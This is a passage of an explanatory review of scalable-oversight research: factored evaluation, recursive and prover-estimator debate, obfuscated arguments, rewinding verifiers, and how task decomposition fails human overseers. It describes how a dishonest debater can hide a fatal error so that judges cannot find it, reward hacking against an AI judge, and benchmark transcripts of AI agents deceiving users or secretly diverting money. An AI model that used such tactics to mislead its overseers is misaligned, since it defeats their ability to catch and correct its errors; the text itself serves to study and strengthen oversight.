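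*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the film-review experiment. A model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning. It then checks each block separately, assuming the results that block relies on are correct. In a final pass, it decides which objections matter. The test used 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. This method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. Precision, the share of reported errors that were real, was about the same (0.77 and 0.76).

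The improvement came partly from separating the steps, but rewriting the proof also seems to help, because it makes each step's premises explicit. On competition problems, judging the rewritten proof in a single call also beat judging the original, while grading the original steps in isolation did worse than the full method. In one proof, an earlier result established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is false for a set containing 1 and −2. The premise was insufficient, like the subclaims about the banned film, and the model caught the gap once the two statements were side by side.

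Mathematics is a favourable case for factored evaluation because a conclusion that follows from its premises still follows whatever else the text contains, whereas one more sentence of a film review can overturn a reasonable inference. Missing context can still lead a judge to reject a correct proof. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, required a model to justify every step in detail and accepted a proof only if all its steps passed. The method accepted none of 10 flawed proofs but rejected 3 of 11 valid ones, because those proofs relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. Judging whole proofs gave about 16 correct verdicts out of 21, while the strict method and plain sentence-by-sentence reading each gave 18. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right with a single request to find flaws. This suggests that a strong model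 may not need the proof divided into steps, although Sun suspects that Gemini's training had included material about these problems.

In artificial arguments, researchers can remove a premise and see whether a judge notices. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chains of simple rules, deleting one rule from each unsound chain. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.903 out of 1 at separating sound from unsound steps when it could use only premises that had already passed, and 0.628 when it judged the whole chain at once. On PRMBench, a set of less artificial reasoning problems, the two methods scored about the same (0.640 and 0.643). Much of the advantage on the artificial chains came from judging later steps that relied on a broken one. The weakest-step rule gains less from this, since it rejects the whole argument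 as soon as a judge catches the first bad step.

Language models, like the human judges, have difficulty with missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of medical consultations and notes with one planted error. Eight judge designs scored each flawed note and its correct version. They ranked the pair correctly 79–94% of the time when the flawed note contained something added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when it left out a fact, where chance is 50%. Rewording the question and taking several votes did not make the judges usable on single notes.

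Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best ordinary scoring design. Even the improved method missed most omissions. The same approach would suit the claim about the banned film. A judge could list what the claim asserts (that the reviewer was glad, and that the politics were the reason) and look for a subclaim that supports each part.

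Evidence that does not hold up in full context needs a different remedy, which is to show the judge more of the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how well three models could tell supported from unsupported statements. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the models still found 98% of the errors they had found with all of it. Ought's judges at depth 1 saw up to 400 characters of quotations, or about 8% of a 5,000-character review, so the choice of passages may have mattered more than the amount. For example, the sentence about a college graduate is useful only if someone recognises that it bears on a claim about high-school students.

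Even when every judge has the full source, checking facts one at a time can miss errors in how the facts relate to one another. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged true events from stories to suggest false causes. In one story, for example, a man is violent before his former partner goes out with someone else. Putting the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.45 when it checked the facts one by one and 64.23 when it judged the whole text, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim into small facts preserves its truth. Zheng and colleagues improved on older fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events. This check catches errors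 in only one kind of relation between facts, and they could add it only because they already knew that splitting the text had lost the order.

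## Decompositions that hide an error in recursive debate

Unlike the experts who built Ought's claim trees, a debater who wants to win has a reason to hide a claim's weak point. In recursive debate, one debater divides a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

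*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program runs on a different version of the library, so the judge only has to check a version number.

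If every claim divides into ten subclaims and there are six levels of division, the full argument ends in a million small claims. The judge looks at only one of them, so the outcome depends on which subclaims the challenger picks. If the main claim is false, a challenger who recognises a false subclaim at every level always reaches a falsehood that the judge can see. A challenger who has to guess finds the error in one debate out of a million if only one of the small claims is false.

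### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems too hard for the judges. The dishonest debaters had many tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. New rules dealt with most of these, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

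Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but no publicly known method can find them in a feasible time. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks some number $X$, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than $X$.

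The honest debater knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could also factor the number. So the honest debater has to guess, and the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again. After twenty divisions there are about a million ranges, and nearly all of them contain no factor. The honest debater almost certainly ends up challenging a true claim and loses.

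The honest debater might instead try to persuade the judge that an error exists without pointing to it. But the honest argument rests on a proof that the quick test is reliable, and the dishonest debater can likewise insist that this proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who cannot say where the flaw is. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

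With RSA-2048, the judge might realise that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof, so failing to find a factor is weaker evidence than failing to find a mistake. Barnes and Christiano therefore do not expect this example to defeat debate. They found no such clue in their physics arguments, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. In two of the honest arguments, the debaters disagreed most about a final claim that one considered nearly certain and the other 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably unrealistic.

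A recipe from formal logic shows how easily such arguments arise. Suppose $F$ is false, and choose a statement $A$ that, as far as anyone knows, has an even chance of being true. Then argue for $F$ with two subclaims, "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if $A$ is true, only the second subclaim is false, and if $A$ is false, only the first is. Each subclaim can be defended in the same way with a new statement. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ small claims, exactly one of them false, and each has a chance of

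$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

of being true. With ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims that are each 99.9% likely to be true, although the conclusion is certainly false. A judge who scored the claims separately would give all of them excellent marks. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the error is, so questioning it cannot reveal the location.

Barnes and Christiano think the problem may also limit iterated amplification, where the equivalent is a decomposition with subquestions that the model cannot answer. A tree that reaches a wrong answer this way can look just like a good one unless somebody expands the whole tree.

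### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which one model writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other model reads all of it and points to one faulty step, and a person judges only that step. An honest opponent can find the error because it can predict how a person would judge each step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, and the honest model does little more work than the argument requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

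But the argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that a person cannot check. If the model reaches its answer in a million steps, and each step takes another million to justify to a person, the full argument has a trillion steps. With one level of recursion, the model could write out its own million steps and expand only the one that its opponent disputes, for a total of two million. However, the opponent would have to choose that step from an argument in the model's own terms, and both sides may be unable to tell which step is wrong, which makes obfuscation possible again.

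The same essay suggests letting the opponent pose similar problems whose answers it already knows. In the RSA-2048 debate, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask which range contains a factor of the product. If the dishonest debater cannot answer, it has no good reason to be confident about the ranges for RSA-2048 either. This works only for some kinds of problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

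Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives the opponent, now called the estimator, an easier job. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the error. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, a debate goes as follows.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
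2. The prover declares this probability too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These new estimates imply a probability for the claim that the prover divided. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference, multiplied by a stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
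5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the chosen claim true (1) or false (0). The prover gains or loses the difference between this verdict and the estimator's probability, again depending on the direction it named.

For example, if the estimator first gives a claim a 30% probability but its estimates for the subclaims imply 80%, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.5 times the stake. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The actual rules use random answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities, which gives the same result on average. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with its answer.

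Suppose now that a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which have to be true, and exactly one is false but neither side knows which. The estimator can give the main claim 0% and each subclaim 90%. This is consistent, because the estimator also reports that exactly one subclaim is false. (If it treated the subclaims as independent, the chance of all ten being true would be $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$, and the prover could profit from the contradiction.) Suppose the prover picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and a person judges it. The prover's average gain is

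$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. An honest challenger in ordinary recursive debate would lose nine out of ten such debates. The estimator breaks even on the subclaim, and the prover gets no opening reward because the estimator gave the main claim a probability of 0%.

### How much work the estimator needs

The estimator's probabilities do not have to be correct in every respect. They only have to contain no errors that this particular prover can exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by correcting a bad set of estimates step by step:

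1. Start by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from the prover's own choices, that distinguishes the estimates from the truth by at least some small amount $\delta$ on average.
3. Move the estimates in the direction the test indicates, and return to step 2.

With $q$ subclaims, the number of corrections is at most proportional to $2^q/\delta^2$. Once no test succeeds, the prover cannot gain from the remaining errors. The final estimator consists of a limited number of simple operations and calls to the prover's strategy, so its computation is a multiple of the prover's, even if the subclaims are too hard for either to solve.

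The multiple allowed by "comparable effort" contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so $q$ has to stay small. Nobody can carry out the corrections in practice, because the test in step 2 compares the estimates with the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but developers still have to find it by training. Because the proof constructs the estimator for a fixed prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

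### Completeness, soundness and stability

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels of division, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for every prover there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

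$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the estimator does more work. A prover that answers more questions correctly can therefore earn more, and training for payoff should push it towards correct answers. This guarantee is about the average over many questions, so the prover may still win some debates with a false answer.

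Stability means that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the main claim. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. Suppose ten studies all support a claim that needs seven of them. At least four studies have to be wrong to reverse the verdict. The expected number of wrong studies is at most $10\epsilon$, so the probability that four or more are wrong is at most $10\epsilon/4$, and $\rho$ is 2.5. If the claim needs all ten studies, a single wrong one is enough to reverse the verdict, and $\rho$ is 10.

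The stakes in the debate rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round. With one division and $\rho = 2.5$, the opening reward is 0.16, and the stake is 0.4 for the division and 1 for the human verdict. If the claim is true and both sides are honest, the prover receives 0.16. What happens if the estimator lies and gives the claim 0%?

The prover loses the opening reward and says "too low". If the estimator then tells the truth about the ten studies, its estimates imply that the claim is true, and the prover gains 0.4. If it instead stays consistent with its lie, it has to maintain that at least four of the ten studies are wrong, so it gives some study a probability of 60% or less of being right. The prover picks that study, the person confirms that it is right, and the prover gains at least 0.4. In both cases, the estimator loses more by lying than it gains.

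If the claim needs all ten studies, the estimator loses less by lying. It says that exactly one study is wrong and gives each a 90% chance of being right. The prover can then gain only 0.1 from the human verdict, less than the 0.16 it would have received from an honest estimator. The same estimates correctly defeated the obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, where one subclaim was false. Here all ten are true, but neither side can show the judge the difference by opening a single branch.

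Setting the stakes for $\rho = 10$ makes the lie unprofitable again, but the honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls to 0.01. With five levels of division, the guarantee is about 1/244 when $\rho$ is 2.5 and 1/1,000,000 when $\rho$ is 10, which is too weak a signal to train on.

The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. The soundness proof does not assume stability, so an estimator can defeat a false claim even if the argument for it is unstable. But an estimator may also defeat a true claim if the prover knows only unstable arguments for it. The protocol then rejects a correct answer rather than accepting a wrong one. This can still be harmful, since the answer might be a warning that a design is dangerous.

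The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun, who are coauthors, found the mistake and corrected the definition so that it limits changes in marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim on its own. Marginal probabilities don't determine how errors are related. If ten subclaims each have a marginal probability of 90%, the chance that all are true is 0% if exactly one is false in every case, 35% if they are independent, and 90% if they are always all true or all false. When the prover picks a subclaim, the debate continues with only that subclaim's marginal probability, so the stability condition has to hold however the errors are related.

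### Which tasks have stable arguments

The contrast is sharper in larger arguments. Suppose a claim has 100 independent subclaims, and compare a version that requires all of them with one that requires any 60.

| Chance that each subclaim is true | Claim needs all 100 | Claim needs any 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 37% | over 99.99% |
| 98% | 13% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 0.003% | over 99.99% |
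| 70% | practically 0% | 99% |

A judge cannot reliably distinguish a 99% chance that each subclaim is true from a 99.9% chance, but this difference decides whether the claim that needs all 100 subclaims is probably false or probably true. The probability of the claim that needs only 60 hardly changes even when the chance for each subclaim falls to 90%. That claim is also still likely to be true if the subclaims are not independent. If each has a 1% chance of being false, on average one is false, so 41 or more can be false at most 1/41 of the time, or about 2.4%. With the same 1% chance for each subclaim, the claim that needs all 100 could be certain to fail.

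Mathematical proofs resemble claims that fail if any subclaim is false. So do many security claims, because an attacker needs only one way into a network, and the claim that a transit design meets every fire regulation. A review of whether a drug works, or a legal case built on many separate pieces of evidence, is closer to a claim that can survive some false subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could treat the two kinds differently, with a program such as the proof checker Lean verifying the mathematical subclaims and debate handling the rest. Nothing comparable to Lean exists for checking how fire regulations apply to a real building.

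Whether an argument is stable depends on more than its subject. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most of the papers on a topic support it. If two thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4, but if only 50 out of 99 do, one mistaken paper reverses the result. The papers also have to be reasonably independent, since ten studies of the same faulty data can all be wrong.

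Some unstable tasks might be redesigned. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest asking several people the same question, or rephrasing it, and taking the majority answer. But this does not necessarily make a long argument stable. If a claim needs a majority of five people to say yes to each of 100 questions, three false answers to the same question, out of 500 answers in total, can overturn it.

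No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many important decisions lack arguments small or robust enough to verify in this way.

### Checking a random part

If an argument is stable and its conclusion is false, many of its subclaims must also be false, so an opponent can find one by chance. Li, Xun and colleagues use this to build a simpler protocol. After the prover divides a claim and says which subclaims are true, the opponent can either show that the verdict is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there.

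Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers support a claim that is false. At least one sixth of all the papers must then be misreported. That is a quarter of the papers the prover counted as supporting the claim, so picking one of those at random finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. With $d$ levels, the chance of following false subclaims all the way down is at least $\rho^{-d}$. For three levels and $\rho = 4$ this is 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates are almost certain to expose the prover. If each level has 99 subclaims, checking the entire tree would take about 970,000 judgements.

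In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that if the best available decomposition has sensitivity $\rho$ at every step, any protocol that relies only on human judgements, without information about how people reach them, needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. Doing better on unstable arguments would require some knowledge of how human judgement works, for example that people who judge one claim correctly tend to judge certain others correctly.

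### Rewinding a single model

All these debates depend on one of the two models arguing for the truth, which developers may be unable to ensure if they trust neither. Chen and colleagues avoid this assumption by having one untrusted model prove its answer to a much weaker verifier. They require the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of its human judgements change. Earlier work had shown that some such requirement is unavoidable, because the verifier may have to check every judgement if the result depends on every one.

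Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this kind of proof cheaper. A developer who runs a model can save its state and restore it later, so the verifier can question the same version of the model many times without it remembering the earlier questions. The check works roughly like this:

1. The model computes a record of its work, including the answer it assumes for each human judgement, and the verifier saves the model's state.
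2. The verifier asks for one entry in the record.
3. The verifier restores the saved state and asks for a different entry, as often as necessary.
4. The verifier checks that the entries fit together and compares a random sample of the assumed answers with real judgements.

Rewinding keeps the model from remembering earlier questions and adjusting each answer to fit the ones before. Barnes and Christiano had used the same idea in their debate rules, which let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about an earlier statement. A person can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

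Suppose that reversing the result takes false answers to more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the judgements. If the model's final answer is wrong, a random sample of $t$ judgements then misses every false one with a probability of at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

Guan and colleagues tried this with a small image classifier in place of the human judge. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many random choices of pixels. About 31% of the votes would have had to change to reverse a typical result, so the verifier needed only about 76 checks to bring the risk of accepting a wrong answer below one in a trillion. It needed about as many checks with 67 million votes as with 256. If $\epsilon$ were 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks.

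The experiment measures the method's resource use in an easy case. Guan and colleagues chose images with fairly clear majorities, and they note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without the model's help, using no more resources. The method becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, which they did not test. The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. Rewinding removes the need for a truthful model, but the method still can't handle obfuscated arguments with a single false step, because those arguments are not robust.

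### Training debaters

A protocol with good incentives still has to work with models that learn by trial and error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports some encouraging results on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model was trained on rewards from an AI judge, the rewards kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem. The experiment did not test recursive debate, so it does not show how well training would work against obfuscated arguments.

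Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages of text, with larger language models in place of the human judge. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to debates that conveyed little information, and the prover did not learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that this kind of training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and they do not think model size alone explains the failure. But they started from a model with only about one billion parameters and trained it for at most 100 rounds. The estimator in the soundness proof leaves a prover no errors to exploit, and an estimator this weak may be far from that.

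## When the division of a task leaves out its purpose

A decomposition can fail even when everyone means well, and just as badly as when a dishonest debater divides an argument so that nobody can find the error. People and models may answer every subtask correctly even though none of the subtasks covers what the overseer needed to know. This is omission, one of the four ways in which a subgoal can diverge from the goal, and it doesn't show up in the subgoal scores.

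### Gardening questions about a deceptive tutor

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model and people share the subtasks of a question. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, divided each question, answered the subtasks and gave its confidence in each answer. A person answered any subtask for which its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the answers into a final answer. It produced 8.86 subtasks per question on average and sent 20% of them to people.

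The test used questions on which the model had been least confident when working alone. The table shows the number of correct answers, with people's answers decided by majority vote. Each item in the last three datasets is a transcript of an AI assistant at work, and the question is whether the assistant's behaviour is suspicious.

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | Divided task | Model alone |
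|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
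| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Dividing the task raised accuracy above that of people working alone by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). FACTS Search suits the method because its questions chain together several facts that a person can look up separately. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the result matched the model's own, so human help contributed almost nothing to the gain.

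Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by 41.7 points, or five questions out of 12. Most of these questions require several kinds of expert knowledge at once, which the raters lacked. But the score for people alone may be too high, because the correct answer was always the first option. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time on this dataset, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions.

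On the deception datasets, all 17 answers from the divided task were wrong. Xu and colleagues report this result in their introduction as "+0pp", which reads as no change, but their appendix shows that accuracy was 0%, a fall of 57, 17 and 100 points from what people achieved alone. The "+0pp" figure is correct only for a version of the system that could fall back on the model's answer to the undivided task, which it did for all 17 transcripts.

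The subtasks explain the failure. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this item into ten questions about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks were about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model answered all of them itself with high confidence. The subtasks for Web of Lies came closer because they included checking the false claim that the assistant was promoting, but none of them was to determine whether the assistant was being deceptive.

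About a third of the transcripts in these datasets were honest, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" would normally get some right. A score of zero suggests that some of the combined answers did not address the question at all, although a sample of 17 transcripts may not be representative.

The rule for involving people could not correct this, because it sent them subtasks on which the model had low confidence, and a question that was never asked had no confidence score. The gardening and spreadsheet questions were easy, so people received 4.0% of the subtasks for Hidden Agenda and 2.3% for SHADE-Arena, compared with 48.6% for FACTS Search. The raters could see the original question beside the subtasks and comment on any of the model's answers, but the interface did not let them enter their own verdict.

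This removed human judgement where it was most useful. People alone were right on 83.3% of the full set of Hidden Agenda test items and the model on 81.7%, but they made different mistakes. People noticed when an assistant was manoeuvring a user into revealing a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. Deception items made up 19.3% of the full test set but a third of the items that only people got right.

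This problem also occurs in tasks other than deception. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini created subtasks to translate each person's statement into formal logic and reported complete confidence in the translations. But none of the subtasks was to work out which statements could be true together, which is what solving the puzzles requires.

### Stating the objective

In the follow-up, published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues tried to preserve the task's purpose when the task was divided. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, first stated the overall objective and explained why each subtask was relevant to it. It could also divide unresolved subtasks again in later rounds, and the rater reviewed the combined answer.

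The total failure on deception did not recur. On 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, panels of three raters were right 71.7% of the time with this help and about 61% without it, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. The new design used a different model and let raters correct the final answer, so the stated objective may not be the only cause of the improvement over the first study.

With assistance, the panels improved slightly overall, from 62.5% to 64.5%. They did 11.5 points better on items that Gemini got right by itself, but 14.4 points worse on items that it got wrong (from 36.2% to 21.8%). They therefore agreed with Gemini more often, whether or not it was right.

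One reason may be that raters had little left to answer. On CulturalBench, a set of 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing a finished argument.

A subtask can be relevant to the objective and still steer the rater. In one item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art, and raters choose the better of two replies. The first engages with the specific worry, while the second opens with generic reassurance. Three unassisted raters all chose the first, as had the person in the original conversation. Three other raters, assisted by a model, saw subtasks such as deciding which reply gave "a more empathetic and detailed validation", with the second reply already filled in as the answer. Another subtask was to decide which reply was better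 overall, and the model had filled that in too. All three assisted raters chose the second reply. The decomposition included the overseer's question, but it also supplied an answer and criteria that favoured that answer.

These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues recruited raters separately for each condition. On one dataset of plans for household robots, the unassisted judgements came from 11 people and the assisted ones from 43, so a few unusually good or bad raters could have affected the results. But there was a similar drop with a second kind of help, in which a different model listed its three most likely answers. On items that model got wrong, the drop was from 36.7% to 20.6%. This makes it more plausible that seeing a model's suggestions caused the drops.

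### Why a better average can mean worse oversight

Let $p$ be the share of items that the model gets right by itself. Let $q_1$ be the panels' accuracy on those items and $q_0$ their accuracy on the rest. Their overall accuracy is

$$p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0.$$

Gemini was right on about 63.4% of items. With help, the panels gained $0.634 \times 11.5 \approx 7.3$ points from items that the model got right and lost $0.366 \times 14.4 \approx 5.3$ points from items that it got wrong, which leaves the overall gain of 2 points. For every 1,000 items, the correct verdicts were approximately:

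| | Model right (634 items) | Model wrong (366 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| Panels with help | 565 | 80 | 645 |
| Copying the model every time | 634 | 0 | 634 |

The last row is hypothetical. Raters who copied the model on every item would be more accurate than the unassisted panels, but they would never correct its errors. Higher average accuracy could therefore reflect either better judgement or greater agreement with the model.

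Whether this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. If the panel's verdict is final and all mistakes are equally bad, 645 correct verdicts are better than 625. But an overseer of an AI system already has the model's answer and needs to know when it is wrong. If the verdicts are then used to train the model, each error the panel repeats reinforces the model's mistake. With help, the panels caught 80 of the model's errors, down from 132 without it. Someone who could always tell whether to trust the model or the panel would be right on 76.6% of items with unassisted panels, but on only about 71.4% with assisted ones.

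Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Raters who judged detailed plans for household robots were less accurate on unsafe plans with help (84.9%) than without it (89.7%), but more accurate on safe plans. An average that counts both kinds of plan equally gives no extra weight to mistakes on the unsafe ones.

The average becomes less informative as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, a loss of 14.4 points on its errors lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. A gain of 0.8 points on the other items is enough to hide that loss. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting $q_0$ separately, but only on test items whose answers they know.

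### Instructions that lose their purpose on the way down

The same loss can occur when no person is involved, because a subagent usually sees only what the orchestrator writes to it. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write instructions for a team of agents. The models often left out shared background that an agent needed. Depending on how the team was organised, they did this in 12.1% to 38.7% of cases for agents that carry out work and 17.3% to 44.9% for agents that review it. The instructions looked complete, so the agent had no obvious reason to ask for more.

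In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build AI agents for scientific applications, and an orchestrator delegates the coding to subagents. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had information that the finished program needed but never passed it to a subagent. Builds for checking regulatory compliance scored 0.18 on average when this happened and 0.44 otherwise. Harder builds may be more prone to this omission, so it may not explain the whole difference.

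An orchestrator can also replace a task's purpose with a wrong guess. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, November 2026) compared a single agent that searches the web with an orchestrator that sends each search to a subagent. The tasks were as easy to divide as possible, since each required finding a few unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. The subagents used the same model and search tools as the single agent, and the orchestrator could not search.

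There were 32 comparisons, covering four models, four kinds of fact, and facts from before and after the models' training data ended. Delegation was less accurate than the single agent in 21 of them when the orchestrator had to delegate everything, and in 22 when it could choose. On older facts, average accuracy was 0.77 both with a single agent and with forced delegation. On newer facts, it was 0.75 with a single agent and 0.66 with forced delegation. GPT-5 had the largest loss. On recent growth figures, it scored 0.89 as a single agent, 0.43 when it could delegate, and 0.35 when it had to.

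Part of the loss came from details that orchestrators added to requests. When GPT-5 was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told a subagent to find the year of a song with that title by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, which was useless for the original question. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked a subagent about a film. The subagent came across the book three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted this.

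When GPT-5 delegated a question about a recent book and added a guess about what kind of work to look for, the guess was right only 4% to 6% of the time. For older books, its guesses were right at least 76% of the time because it could recognise the titles. A single agent makes such guesses too, but it can notice a conflict because it sees the original request and the search results together.

Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would also remove useful details. In one case, an orchestrator added the author's name, which helped a subagent find the right book. A less drastic remedy, which Stojanovska and colleagues did not test, is to send the user's exact words along with the orchestrator's version. This adds little text for a list of books, but for a hundred-page transit design it would undo much of the saving from dividing the task.

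For oversight tasks, Xu and colleagues propose telling the model what kind of task it is dividing and requiring a subtask for the step that decides the answer. Combined with an explanation of each subtask's relevance, this should prevent crude failures, since nobody could easily explain how weed removal bears on whether a tutor is deceptive. But explaining the listed subtasks does not reveal which ones are missing. In the gardening conversation, the deciding step is "is this assistant behaving suspiciously?", which is the original question, and whoever answers it needs to see the whole conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. This would probably preserve the purpose better than any list of subtasks, but it would give up the small, isolated contexts that define factored cognition.

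### Findings that do not come back up

Information also gets lost when workers return their results. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes agents that split up the diagnosis of a computer problem. If a worker computes something important but does not pass it to whatever writes the final verdict, the result has no effect on that verdict.

In the web-search experiments, the orchestrator received each subagent's final answer but not the record of its search. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but an orchestrator that receives only an answer may send the next subagent to the same blocked page.

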